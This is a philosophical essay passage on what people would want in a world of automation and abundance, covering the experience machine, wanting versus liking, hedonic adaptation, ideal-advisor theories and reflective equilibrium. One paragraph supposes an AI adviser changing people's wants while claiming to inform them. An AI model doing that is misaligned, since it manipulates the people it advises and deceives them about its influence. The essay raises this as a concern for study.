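Predictions of what people would choose should also take status quo bias into account. If people tend to keep the life they have, most adults today would probably refuse Nozick's experience machine. Children who grew up mainly in simulated worlds might be just as reluctant to leave them. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) discusses Second Life, an online virtual world where some people find meaning and fulfilment. They meet real people there, though, so they have more contact with reality than someone in Nozick's machine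 would.

### Wanting and liking

In all these examples, people know they will enjoy what they get. In real life they have to guess, often from how strongly something attracts them.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking", the enjoyment of a reward, from "wanting", the pull towards it. The dominant theory in the 1980s was that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure, and Berridge and Terry Robinson recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they believed it too. But repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine produced pleasure, addicts should come to enjoy their drugs more and be satisfied with smaller doses, and nobody thinks addiction works like that.

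Berridge began to change his mind after experiments on how animals react to tastes. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar. He found that rats with almost no dopamine still did this, although they did not try to feed themselves and would have starved without help. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* he traces liking to a small and fragile brain circuit and wanting to a more robust one. He suggests this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

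*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes Berridge's "wanting" from wanting in the ordinary sense. A person who wants something in the ordinary sense has a goal she can state, such as getting a promotion. "Wanting" in quotation marks is an urge triggered by something in her surroundings, and its strength depends partly on the state of her dopamine system at the time. A guest at a party can feel a strong urge to take another crisp without having the goal of eating more, and she may not enjoy it much. According to *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, tempting food can lead people to eat more without a matching increase in enjoyment, and sometimes has its strongest effect when they are already full.

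The distinction matters for any technology that acts directly on the brain. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their brains, and many people assumed the rats were in bliss. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein later found that brain stimulation could make rats eat more without any sign that they liked the food more. A man who spent all day pressing the button on an implant might similarly feel a very strong urge to press it but get little enjoyment, in which case the number of presses would be a poor measure of his happiness.

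People can also feel too little desire for things they would enjoy. Many have to be persuaded to go to a party, then enjoy it enough to be among the last to leave.

### Getting used to pleasure

Even a pleasure that people enjoy may fade as they get used to it, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Weijers gives the common example of lottery winners, who tend to feel happier until they get used to their wealth or squander it. In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 winners were not significantly happier than people who hadn't won, and that they took less pleasure in ordinary things such as eating breakfast. But people don't always adapt fully to money. In a much larger Swedish study from 2020, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, although the effect on their reported happiness was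 smaller.

A simple model shows why adaptation makes it hard to learn much from what people pursue. Suppose a person's enjoyment each month is s − b, where s is the amount of some pleasure she gets and b is the amount she is used to. At first b is zero, and each month it moves halfway towards s.

If s rises to 10 and stays there, her enjoyment is 10 in the first month, then 5, then 2.5, and by the seventh month it is below 0.2. If the supply then stops, her enjoyment falls to almost −10. So she would fight hard to keep something she had almost stopped enjoying, and an observer watching her might conclude that it made her very happy. Even with an unlimited supply, she would have to take 5 more units every month to go on feeling as she did in the first, and so would need 65 by the twelfth.

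Real adaptation is slower and less regular than this, and people adapt to some things much more than others. The model also leaves out the order of good things. Nozick observed that most of us would prefer a life of increasing happiness to one of decreasing happiness with the same total, and would accept a somewhat lower total to have it. A person who had unlimited pleasure from her first day would have no room for improvement.

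Someone could also enjoy a pleasure for years and still wish it played a smaller part in her life, as the lung specialist who smokes may wish even if she enjoys every cigarette. So if a man now spends every free evening on video games, we know he is drawn to them after work, but not whether he would enjoy them all day or be glad to have spent his life on them.

### What else Bostrom thinks people could value

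If people could alter their own minds, they might be able to turn off adaptation, along with boredom and loneliness. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what would be left for them to do if AI also did everything that needed doing. Nozick had already imagined a transformation machine, which makes you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, and a result machine, which brings about anything you could have brought about yourself. He thought people might still want to live their own lives in contact with reality, and that no machine could do this for them.

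Bostrom gives a more detailed answer, which starts with pleasure. He takes pleasure seriously because a life that felt wonderful nearly all the time would already be a huge improvement on most lives today. He then adds what he calls the texture of experience. A woman absorbed in a string quartet and a man staring at a wall after taking a drug may feel equally good, but her experience has much more in it. He also includes activities people could do for their own sake, such as dancing.

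People could also set themselves artificial purposes. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with her own swing, so a machine that dropped it in would be no use to her. People could get other purposes from traditions and from one another, as with the favour for a friend. If a mother wants her daughter at her birthday dinner, an AI can't go in the daughter's place.

But once people can alter their minds, it is less clear why they would bother with any of this. The golfer could give herself the satisfaction of a good round without leaving the house. The man staring at the wall could make himself find it fascinating for a thousand years. Bostrom replies that the man would have a boring life even if he never felt bored. A hedonist won't accept this, because hedonists judge a life only by how it feels to the person living it.

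The experiments suggest that many people would side with Bostrom, perhaps more than would refuse the experience machine. Weijers's students had to choose between a real life and a much more enjoyable one. People who could set their own mood wouldn't have to make that choice, because they could feel as good on a golf course as in a tank. They would be more like Rowland's Boris, who about 90% of people thought should choose reality. When the happiness is equal, even a slight preference for reality is enough to decide. But people who could set their mood would still have to choose between reality and things that only a simulation could give them, such as being the best golfer in the world.

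### The hedonists' reply

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering and raise everyone's normal level of happiness while they go on living in the real world. Moods would range from good to wonderful. People would still enjoy some things more than others, so they would still have reasons to see friends or finish a book.

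Pearce's proposal is closer to the pill than to the machine, so most of Nozick's objections don't apply to it. It also deals with adaptation, because it changes the level of happiness people return to. In the model, this would add the same amount to everyone's enjoyment every month.

Many people find the idea repellent anyway. Pearce blames this largely on the conditions that shaped us. Anxious and dissatisfied ancestors may have left more children, but that doesn't mean anxiety and dissatisfaction were good for them. And as long as people couldn't escape suffering, they had a motive to find value in it. He compares resistance to engineered happiness with nineteenth-century objections to anaesthetics, such as that pain in surgery or childbirth was useful or part of God's plan. If he is right, the resistance is an adaptive preference, and it should weaken once people can have the happiness.

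Other hedonists try to explain away the preference for reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Matthew Silverstein's view that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. That would mean people who knowingly choose the less pleasant life are following an unconscious desire for pleasure. This is possible, but nobody has shown that such a desire exists. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that people confuse what is good for a person with what is morally good. A real novelist gives other people something to read, unlike a novelist in a tank, so her life may seem better for her when it is only better for her readers. That might explain some of the answers about Boris, although Rowland told people to ignore the effects on everyone else.

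A weakness of Pearce's argument from evolution is that we evolved to like pleasure too. If evolutionary origins discredit our desire for contact with reality, they seem to discredit our desire for bliss as well. A hedonist can answer that we don't need to trust the desire for bliss, because we can feel that pleasure is good. But the deceived children in Nozick's example would feel that too, and most parents still wouldn't choose that life for them.

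Pearce's claim is more plausible as a prediction. Hardly anyone now wants an operation without an anaesthetic, so objections to pain relief can disappear within a few generations. Weijers's figures are weak evidence that a similar change has begun. In 2012, 16% accepted the machine, and in 2019, 42% did, but the first group were students, the second were adults recruited online, and the questions were different. Pain relief is also easier to accept than permanent good cheer.

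Grief is probably the hardest case for Pearce. A widower in his world would feel worse than usual after his wife died, but still better than most of us do on an ordinary day. Some people would be glad for him, while others would wonder whether he had understood what he had lost.

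## What would people want if they were fully informed?

Pearce thinks that people who reject engineered happiness would accept it if they weren't so used to suffering. His critics suspect that anyone who accepted it wouldn't have understood what they were giving up. Each side expects a better-informed person to agree with it. Philosophers have tried to turn this kind of argument into a test that applies to any desire, by asking what a person would want if they knew the facts, could imagine their options accurately and reasoned well.

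### Why present wants need correcting

People often want things because they have the facts wrong. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know it is a simple robot with no feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way. Others lack experience. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. People can also be confused about themselves, like Carlsmith's Betty, who is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she realised she had taken it up to impress a friend. Some people know the facts without taking them in. One example is Denny, who knows that $10,000 would save several lives and is still inclined to spend it on a grand piano, but would give the money away if he pictured those lives vividly.

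So getting what you want isn't always good for you. We could respond by ignoring wants and drawing up a list of things that are good for everybody, but then a person might have everything on the list and care about none of it. Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), asks why anyone should take an interest in her own good if it needn't have any connection with what motivates her. Many philosophers have therefore kept the link to a person's wants and tried to correct the conditions in which she forms them. Their theories have roughly this form:

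X is good for A if A, fully informed and rational, would want actual A to want X.

Norlin (1995) frames this as a person asking what her fully informed self, or "Ideal Advisor", would have her pursue.

### From repeated exposure to advice

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person calls the relevant facts to mind, vividly and repeatedly, at moments when they could affect what she wants, and nobody praises, blames or persuades her. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it, and as irrational if it would fade.

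Brandt thought of many wants as conditioned responses, which can weaken when the facts don't support them. A man bitten by a dog as a child may dislike all dogs until he has thought often enough about how few of them bite. Brandt also counted as mistaken some wants that early deprivation had made too strong. These matter for a world of abundance, where someone who grew up poor might keep saving after nobody needs savings. If he would lose this desire by repeatedly reminding himself that he will never be poor again, the desire fails the test.

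One problem is that repeated exposure can change a want without revealing any mistake. Allan Gibbard pointed out that a person who kept vividly in mind what was happening inside his companions' stomachs might stop wanting to eat in company. A want might also survive only because it is hard to change. If evolution gave us the desire to outrank others, that desire could persist through any number of repetitions, and Brandt would then have to call it rational. Brandt also asked only for the information available in the person's own day. The blogger Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, notes Loeb's objection that a person's good would then depend on the state of science.

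In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines an adviser instead. He starts with an actual person, A, and gives her complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and perfect skill at choosing means to her ends. He calls this idealized person A+ and asks what she would want herself to want if she were in A's position.

Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't realise it, as travellers often don't, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Lonnie-Plus, his ideal adviser, knows this and also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear liquids, but would still want Lonnie to want them. So clear liquids are good for Lonnie, although he wants milk. Tad, another traveller in the same state, happens to want clear liquids, and he perks up while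 Lonnie stays listless.

Railton thinks differences like this are evidence of what is good for people, and that what is good for them can help explain how their desires change. A traveller who notices which drinks make him feel better may come to want those. But people have had a lot of practice with thirst and almost none with permanent abundance, so we should expect their wants to be less reliable when abundance is permanent.

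What matters is what the adviser wants for A, not what she wants for herself. A+ already has all the information, so she has no use for more, but she may well want A to seek some. Michael Smith, who defended a related theory in *The Moral Problem* (1994), later illustrated the point with a squash player who has just lost badly. If the player were fully rational, he would be calm and would want to shake his opponent's hand. But he is so angry that he would probably hit his opponent if he went over, so a sensible adviser would tell him to leave the court.

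Smith's theory is about what people have reason to do. The ideal self must have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and must deliberate correctly, which includes making its desires more coherent. Smith also expects fully rational people to end up with the same desires about what to do in any given situation, a much stronger claim than the others make. David Lewis's 1989 theory requires less. He held that to value something is to want to want it, and that something is a value if we would value it after imagining it as fully as possible. As Sobel notes, this requires a completely accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact.

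Railton's adviser has to consider A's actual circumstances, and knowing more doesn't remove scarcity from them. So Ruth's adviser would have to consider Ruth's mortgage and might well tell her to want the promotion. To find out what Ruth would want in a world with advanced AI, we have to change her circumstances as well as her knowledge, and the two changes can affect the same want in opposite ways. Learning what her father's care will cost might make Ruth want a higher salary even more, while abundance would remove that reason for wanting it.

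### A competitor and a pleasure-seeker

Suppose machines do all the paid work. Owen spends sixty hours a week on chess because he wants to be one of the hundred best human players in the country. Mina plans to get an implant that will give her intense pleasure all day. To apply the schema, we need to know what Owen-Plus and Mina-Plus would want for Owen and Mina. That depends on what we improve about Owen and Mina when we imagine their Plus versions.

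We might start by correcting their factual beliefs. Owen expects his former colleagues to admire him if he succeeds, but none of them follows chess. If he wants the ranking only for their admiration, Owen-Plus would tell him to give it up, but their indifference wouldn't matter if he just wants to rank above the other players. Mina may also be mistaken, because her implant might mainly produce an urge to keep it switched on, which Berridge would call "wanting" without much "liking". But if the pleasure is as good as she expects, learning the facts won't put her off.

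Experience could change both verdicts. If Owen remembered reaching ninetieth place, he might recall enjoying it for a week and then worrying about the player in eighty-ninth. Mina's case is harder. Carlsmith imagines bliss-inducing machines that regularly leave people convinced that time in them is the highest good, because of the strong reward signals their brains received. Suppose Mina now cares more about her friends than about pleasure, and a month with the implant would reverse this. She might have learned how good the pleasure is, or she might have become addicted. Travel and romantic love also change people by rewarding them, so we can't dismiss her new opinion just because a reward produced it. An adviser who had used the implant would recommend it, but one who only knew the facts about it might not.

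Better reasoning might help less than we expect. Owen wants to beat his friends at the club and also wants none of them to feel like a failure. If he thought clearly, he would see that he can't have both, but he might still not know which to give up. Mina's desires may not conflict at all.

Many people would also expect an ideal adviser to have a better character, but its advice would depend on which virtues we chose. A kinder Owen might lose interest in beating anyone, but a more disciplined Owen might train for seventy hours. Mina might refuse the implant for her friends' sake if she were more loyal, or get it sooner if she were bolder. We could choose the virtues that Owen and Mina wish they had, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition appeals partly to people as they wish they were. But Owen's wish to be less competitive is another desire, and we would still have to explain why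 it should overrule his desire to win.

Railton accepts that fully informed people may not all want respectable things, because some may need rather unappetising things to flourish. He would rather call a desire cruel or philistine than deny that satisfying it could ever be part of anyone's good. His theory therefore allows that a life of rivalry, or of continuous bliss, could be the best one for a particular person.

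### Comparing whole lives

An adviser can't judge between two lives unless she knows what they are like, and people seem to learn some things only by living them. Sobel argued in 1994 that no single adviser could know all of a person's possible lives in this way. One of his examples is a first kiss. To know what each of a woman's possible first kisses would be like, her adviser would have to experience them all. But after the first few, the adviser could no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never kissed anybody.

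Comparing lives after automation would raise the same difficulty. A man who has never been ambitious might be happy growing beans, but an adviser who remembered winning elections wouldn't experience his days as he does. She could perhaps forget her other lives while she lived his, but she would eventually have to compare them. If she judged each life while living it, her judgements might conflict. If she waited until she had recovered all her memories, she would be judging from a new point of view, and it is unclear why that one should be authoritative.

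Gwern replies in *Against utilitarianism* that the argument works only if the adviser must never be wrong, a standard that no moral system could meet. He also describes replies from three theses. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Gerald Beaulieu thinks an adviser with a good enough memory could appreciate very different points of view. Anton Tupa doubts that the adviser would have to adopt the point of view of a life to assess it.

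A reader of the post offers a simpler reply. Suppose Alice and Bob each live for one day. Alice spends it reading a good book, and Bob spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. We can easily tell which life was better without having lived either. Another reader adds that an adviser needn't rank every pair of lives, because some may be incomparable, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

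These two replies seem right, though they defend a weaker theory than the original. An adviser could rule out many bad lives without identifying the best one. But choosing between an ambitious life and a contented life without ambition is probably one of the harder comparisons, and many people would face it if nobody had to work.

### Why listen to a stranger?

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that an adviser who had learned everything might be so unlike the person she was advising that her advice carried no authority. According to Norlin, Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition, that the goals by which we judge someone's life shouldn't be completely alien to her own. An adviser who had gained new concerns along with her knowledge might recommend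 things that meant nothing to the actual person. Her advice would then be no better than the list of good things that the theory was meant to replace.

Carlsmith thinks that a being with full information would be more like a god than a well-read human. As an extreme example, he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain why, except that it is a bit like happiness, and he warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can see the appeal of the puppies, and he doesn't know how he could tell whether galaxy Joe has noticed something precious or gone wrong. He also asks whether someone deciding to put down a dog should consult a version of the dog with a galaxy-sized brain.

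Railton tried to limit the problem by asking what the adviser would want in the actual person's place. He admits that the adviser may be psychologically unable to set her own desires aside, and compares this to how asking people about their preferences can change the answers. He concludes that we need to be cautious when measuring people's interests. But Rosati questions the adviser's authority as well as our ability to measure what she wants. Even if we knew exactly what galaxy Ruth wanted for Ruth, Ruth might reasonably ask why she should care.

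Rosati also argued that these theories can't properly address what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), replied that her ideals are part of her motives. Ruth's wish to stop competing with her brother is as much hers as her desire to beat him, so her adviser would have to consider both. This seems a good answer, but it leaves open how much weight the adviser should give the wish.

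Advice from somebody better informed isn't always alienating. Sobel remarks that only a very odd person would refuse to ask locals about restaurants because their answers would give her desires that seemed alien to her. But we usually ask people whose tastes we expect to be like ours. An adviser's authority probably depends on that similarity, so a Ruth who had spent a year without work might be a better guide for Ruth than one who had lived ten thousand lives. Sobel once suggested that a perfectly informed adviser might find us so pathetic that she would wish us dead. Gwern thinks this wrongly attributes human reactions to an ideal being. If he is right, that may be another reason to wonder how well such a being could speak for a human.

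### Why correct wants at all?

In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone who believes that our wants create value should want to correct them. As Sobel explains the argument, it makes sense to change a watch's battery because there is a correct time, which the watch may fail to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no such reason. Similarly, if Ruth's wants make things good for her, there seems to be no reason to improve them. Improving them to match what is really good for her assumes that something is good for her independently of her wants. Enoch thought that theorists had turned to informed wants because actual wants gave implausible answers, and he considered this move ad hoc.

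Sobel replies that informed wants are more truly wants for the things themselves. Researchers who wanted to know which ice cream a woman liked best might have her rinse her mouth between flavours, vary the order and make sure she was equally hungry each time. They wouldn't need any view about which flavour she ought to prefer, because they would only be helping her respond to the flavours as they are. Similarly, if Ruth wants the promotion without knowing how much of the job is budgets, in a sense she wants an imagined job rather than the real one.

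Railton could also answer with his view that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear liquids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus wants him to have them because of those facts. He compares this to radioactive decay, where an ideally informed person would give an event a probability of one in five because that is its probability. Her judgement doesn't make it so. On this view Lonnie-Plus is quite like a good watch, which shows the time but doesn't determine it. However, Railton picks out the relevant facts by asking which ones Lonnie-Plus would base his wants on, so Enoch could ask why Lonnie-Plus's wants should decide which facts are relevant.

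Enoch conceded that his objection doesn't defeat theorists who openly revise the ordinary idea of value. He continued the dispute with Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply justifies giving the adviser an accurate picture of the options, but not making her calmer or kinder, because an angry person can know exactly what an option is like. The ice cream example is also unusually easy, because the woman presumably wants whichever flavour she will enjoy most, and information helps her get what she already wants. But when Mina tries the implant, the experience may change what she wants for its own sake.

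The philosopher Donald Hubin avoids this difficulty by relying on the intrinsic wants a person actually has and using information only to work out how to satisfy them. On his approach, Owen is still mistaken about how to win his colleagues' admiration, but if the implant gave Mina a new intrinsic want, that wouldn't show she had been wrong before. Enoch thinks this approach also needs a justification, since it counts some actual wants and ignores others. Still, Hubin and Sobel would both correct Owen's mistake, so we can too without settling their disagreement.

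### Which ideal self?

Carlsmith argues that there are many fully informed versions of each person, that they may want different things, and that nothing outside the person determines which of them to follow. The objections so far have mostly assumed that there is only one such version.

Even full information might not produce a single answer, because the order in which a person learned things could affect what she ended up wanting. Railton hoped that the order wouldn't matter in the end, but called this a big "if". He also thought that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so a person's complete set of beliefs might determine most of her desires. Carlsmith, who is more doubtful, imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. She now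 sees the change as brainwashing, but if she read the novel, she would believe that she had discovered a better way to live. We can't decide whether her ideal self has read the novel just by defining that self as the best-informed version of her.

We could let her choose the procedure for improving her own wants, but she may be undecided about that too, or choose badly. She might choose one that locked in her present opinions before she had learned much, and we would want to call that a mistake. Asking which procedure she would choose if she were better informed doesn't solve the problem, because we would need another procedure to inform her. Carlsmith compares this approach to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would select. Adding the condition that she approve of the procedure after going through it doesn't help much either, because a thorough enough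 brainwashing would pass that test.

It is also hard to know how much reflection is enough. If ten copies of a person thought about a question for a thousand years, they might still miss something that a hundred copies would notice in a million years. A scientist can stop checking her result when the chance that it fails to match the facts is small enough. But on the view Carlsmith is discussing, the result of the ideal procedure is what makes things valuable, so there is no independent fact for it to match, and any limit on the procedure can look arbitrary.

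Carlsmith concludes that choosing whom to trust is partly an act of self-creation. One of his friends worried that his own ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self. Even if he would become like Voldemort under certain conditions, he would still have to decide what to do about it. Owen could likewise learn that he would be even more competitive with perfect information, and resolve to play less.

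Carlsmith doesn't think that any choice is as good as any other. He says that it would be a mistake for him to devote his life to eating bricks, because none of the remotely plausible versions of his ideal self would want to. Wide agreement among these versions could therefore still guide him. Where they disagree, he would have to choose, and he admits that he hasn't worked out what makes such a choice more than arbitrary. He points out that he wouldn't be indifferent, as he would be between two identical tins of soup, but caring about a choice isn't the same as having a reason for it.

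### Correcting one mistake at a time

A person can correct a particular mistake without knowing what her ideal self would want. She needs to identify the mistake in terms she already accepts. Owen cares whether his colleagues will admire him, so he can ask them. If he learns that they won't and no longer wants the ranking, he has good reason to think his desire depended on the mistake. If he still wants it, he has at least learned admiration wasn't his only motive.

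Lack of experience is easiest to correct when a person can try something and then go back. Someone who thinks she would love or hate life without a job can take a few months off, if she can afford to. She could write down what she wants before she starts, after a month, and when she is back at work. If her answer changes only while she is tired or has just come back from a holiday, she might give that change less weight. This wouldn't show her what life would be like if nobody worked, but it would be better evidence than a guess.

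Mina's implant is harder to test, because it could change her standards for judging it. She could learn something from people who had used one for a year and then had it taken out, whether they missed it badly, as an addict would, or were relieved. But if all of them had changed their minds about what mattered in life, she would have to decide whether to risk the same change before she knew whether she would be glad of it.

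An AI adviser could make many of these corrections much easier, but it could also change people's wants while claiming to inform them. Carlsmith discusses one possible warning sign, that the method of persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If an adviser could have talked Ruth into or out of the promotion equally easily, she learns little from its success about which she would want if she knew more. This criterion is imperfect. People become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and we don't usually find the attachment suspect for that reason. The criterion also doesn't catch the egoist novel, which may work only because of its content.

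Somebody who doesn't know what she wants could reasonably argue that she has nothing to lose by trusting a longer process of reflection. If all such processes lead to the same answer, she will reach it, and if they don't, there was no right answer to miss. But a woman who is certain that she wants to bring up her own children has something to lose if a process she barely understands would lead her to stop caring about them. She might still want to know why it would have that effect. She could also accept changes in small steps, approving of each before taking the next, though a long enough series could still lead to an outcome she would now reject.

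Carlsmith describes a fairly modest adviser that he does trust, a ghost version of himself with unlimited time and patience that can visit any place or period and see how different choices would turn out. The ghost isn't much cleverer than he is and can't understand anything he couldn't. He says he trusts it more for that reason, and that his confidence would fade if it became something he could no longer understand.

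A ghost like that could tell Ruth what she has lost through her rivalry with her brother, and perhaps that he stopped competing years ago. If she only wanted him to admit that she had won, she might give up the contest. But she wants to outdo him for its own sake and is ashamed of wanting to, and she might feel both just as strongly after hearing everything the ghost could tell her.

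## Can reflection show people what they want?

Nobody can consult an ideal adviser, but Ruth could start with what she already believes about work, look for contradictions, and decide what to change. If she kept going until her beliefs supported one another, she would be in reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, some philosophers think working towards this state is the only defensible method in ethics, and many more use the method without saying so.

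### Adjusting judgements and principles

*Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the method to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He proposed justifying rules of reasoning by testing them against the particular inferences we accept, and testing those inferences against the rules. For example, a gambler may think that red is due at roulette because the last five spins came up black. He is assuming that an event becomes more likely the longer it hasn't happened. By that rule, a dead relative becomes more likely to phone with each passing year. The gambler won't accept that, so he has to give up the rule, and then he has no reason to bet on red.

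John Rawls named the method "reflective equilibrium" and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is reasonably well informed, isn't frightened or upset, and doesn't stand to gain or lose from the answer. She then looks for general principles that would explain them. If a principle conflicts with a judgement, she can change either one.

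Rawls's conditions are hard to meet when the subject is work, because almost everybody stands to gain or lose from what society decides about it. He also allowed people to leave out judgements they have little confidence in. The philosopher Joseph Raz saw no reason to dismiss these in advance, since reflection will probably remove the mistaken ones anyway. His objection is particularly strong for a world without jobs, because most people are unsure what to think about it. If they left out every hesitant judgement, they would be reasoning almost entirely from convictions about the present world.

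Rawls distinguished a narrow and a wide form of reflective equilibrium, and Norman Daniels developed the distinction in 1979. In the narrow form, a person finds principles that fit what she already thinks, making only minor changes to her views. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares this to writing a grammar that describes how a native speaker talks. In the wide form, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, such as psychology and economics. She may change her mind completely.

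Daniels added that these background theories need some support of their own. Suppose Ruth argues that people need jobs because humans are workers by nature. If she believes this theory only because people seem to need jobs, it adds nothing to what she already believed. It would add something if she had independent evidence for it, such as evidence about how hunter-gatherers spend their time.

A person can work towards reflective equilibrium with the knowledge she has, which she can't do with an ideal adviser's verdict. Only principles she comes to accept can affect the outcome, so she is also less likely to end up with advice that means nothing to her, which was Rosati's worry. Wide reflective equilibrium is still an ideal, since it would require her to consider every plausible principle and argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could do that, but she can make progress towards it without reaching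 it.

Reflective equilibrium would give Ruth a view about what matters, which isn't quite the same as knowing what she wants. The lung specialist may have thought carefully about smoking years ago and still want a cigarette. So the method mainly helps to find "deeper" wants, meaning those that people endorse. Rawls called it "a kind of psychology", and *Rawls’ Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* contrasts his partly psychological account with Daniels's, which deliberately avoids psychology. To learn what Ruth would endorse, we can treat the method as psychology and leave open whether her conclusions are true.

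### Does dignity depend on having a job?

Suppose Ruth agrees with the two thirds of Americans who told Blue Rose that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. She also thinks that her six-year-old niece and her retired father, who contentedly spends most days fishing, have dignity. These judgements conflict because neither her niece nor her father has a job.

Before she revises anything, Ruth should check whether she means the same thing by "dignity" each time. When she says her niece has dignity, she may mean that nobody is entitled to humiliate or neglect her. When she says people need jobs for dignity, she may mean that they need them to respect themselves. If so, the two claims don't conflict, and she can ask separately what each kind of dignity requires. They conflict only if she means the same thing both times, something like a person's standing as someone who counts.

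The smallest change would be to exempt the old and the young, so that only people of working age need jobs. This removes the contradiction, but Ruth now needs a reason for the exemption. She might say that her father has done his share and that her niece will do hers later. Her real principle would then be that people should do a fair share of the work. Once machines do all the work, that principle no longer gives people a reason to have jobs.

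Ruth might decide instead that people need to be useful. That would explain why an unpaid carer has as much dignity as a nurse. But her niece isn't much use to anybody, and neither is her father when he is fishing, so Ruth would have to count being good company as useful or give up one of her judgements. If she keeps the principle, a world without jobs looks threatening, because people could be useful only where somebody wanted a particular person, as a mother wants her daughter at her birthday dinner.

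Or she might think people need to choose how they live. Her father chose to retire, and she finds it plausible that he would have lost some dignity if his employer had forced him out. Her niece chooses very little, so Ruth might add that children only need the chance to start choosing as they grow up. On this principle, a world without jobs could be better than ours, since most people today can't choose not to work. It could also be much worse, if people had plenty of money but no say in how governments or AI systems ran their lives.

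Finally, she might conclude that dignity needs no activity at all. This easily fits her father and her niece, as well as a newborn baby or a man with advanced dementia. But she would have to give up her belief about jobs, so she should ask why it seemed true. The unemployed Germans who became more satisfied when they officially retired suggest one explanation. People without jobs lose the respect of others, and Ruth may have mistaken this for a loss of dignity. On this view, a world without jobs would take away nobody's dignity, though people might want to be useful for other reasons.

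The last principle fits these cases best, but other cases might count against it. If Ruth thought of a healthy man of thirty who lets his exhausted mother support him, she might feel that he lacks dignity. She could reply that he lacks consideration for his mother rather than dignity. She can learn something without settling this, because none of the revisions makes dignity depend on paid work in a world where machines do it all. So unless she is willing to say that her father and her niece have no dignity, she can give up the idea that people will always need jobs to have dignity, even before she knows what they do need.

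### A formal model

The example leaves it vague what makes one set of beliefs better than another. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) specifies the method in enough detail for a computer to follow. Its model has a fixed list of sentences, some of which imply or contradict others. A simulated reasoner's commitments are the sentences it accepts, and its theory is a set of sentences that serve as principles. The theory must be consistent, though the commitments can contain hidden contradictions.

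Each combination of commitments C and theory T gets a score, which also depends on the initial commitments C₀:

Z = a × account(C, T) + s × systematicity(T) + f × faithfulness(C, C₀).

The weights a, s and f add up to 1. Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. It falls if the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the reasoner doesn't accept. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness falls when the reasoner denies or drops initial commitments, but not when they add new ones.

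The reasoner picks the theory that scores best given its commitments, then the commitments that score best given its theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. The process always stops, because there are a finite number of combinations of theory and commitments and no change lowers the score. Of 500 runs from random starting points, 95% reached the best possible score. Three quarters of those also reached what Beisbart and colleagues call a full equilibrium, in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else.

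Ruth could keep "people need jobs to have dignity" as her theory and deny that her father and niece have dignity, or she could adopt "dignity needs no activity" and drop the judgement about jobs. Either way, a single principle settles every case, so the two options tie on account and systematicity. If faithfulness is the share of her three initial judgements that she keeps, the first option scores 1/3 and the second scores 2/3, so the second is better overall.

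But suppose she had also started out convinced that the man who lives off his mother and a lottery winner who never works both lack dignity. The theory about jobs would now keep three of her five judgements and the other theory only two, so she would reach the opposite conclusion. It seems wrong that she could change the result just by thinking of more examples on one side. Part of the problem is that the model counts every commitment equally. Beisbart and colleagues left out differences in strength to keep the model simple, and say that these differences would be easy to add. If Ruth is much surer about her niece than about the lottery winner, her judgement about her niece should count for more.

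The weights also affect how conservative the method is, and nobody has settled what they should be. Beisbart and colleagues mostly used 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. With enough weight on faithfulness, Ruth would keep all three of her original judgements despite the contradiction.

### Different routes to different conclusions

Even a fixed starting point and fixed weights may not determine the result. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, the reasoner starts with five commitments, A to E. One principle implies A, B and C but contradicts D. A rival principle implies C, D and E but contradicts B. The two principles do equally well, and a random choice decides which one the reasoner ends up with.

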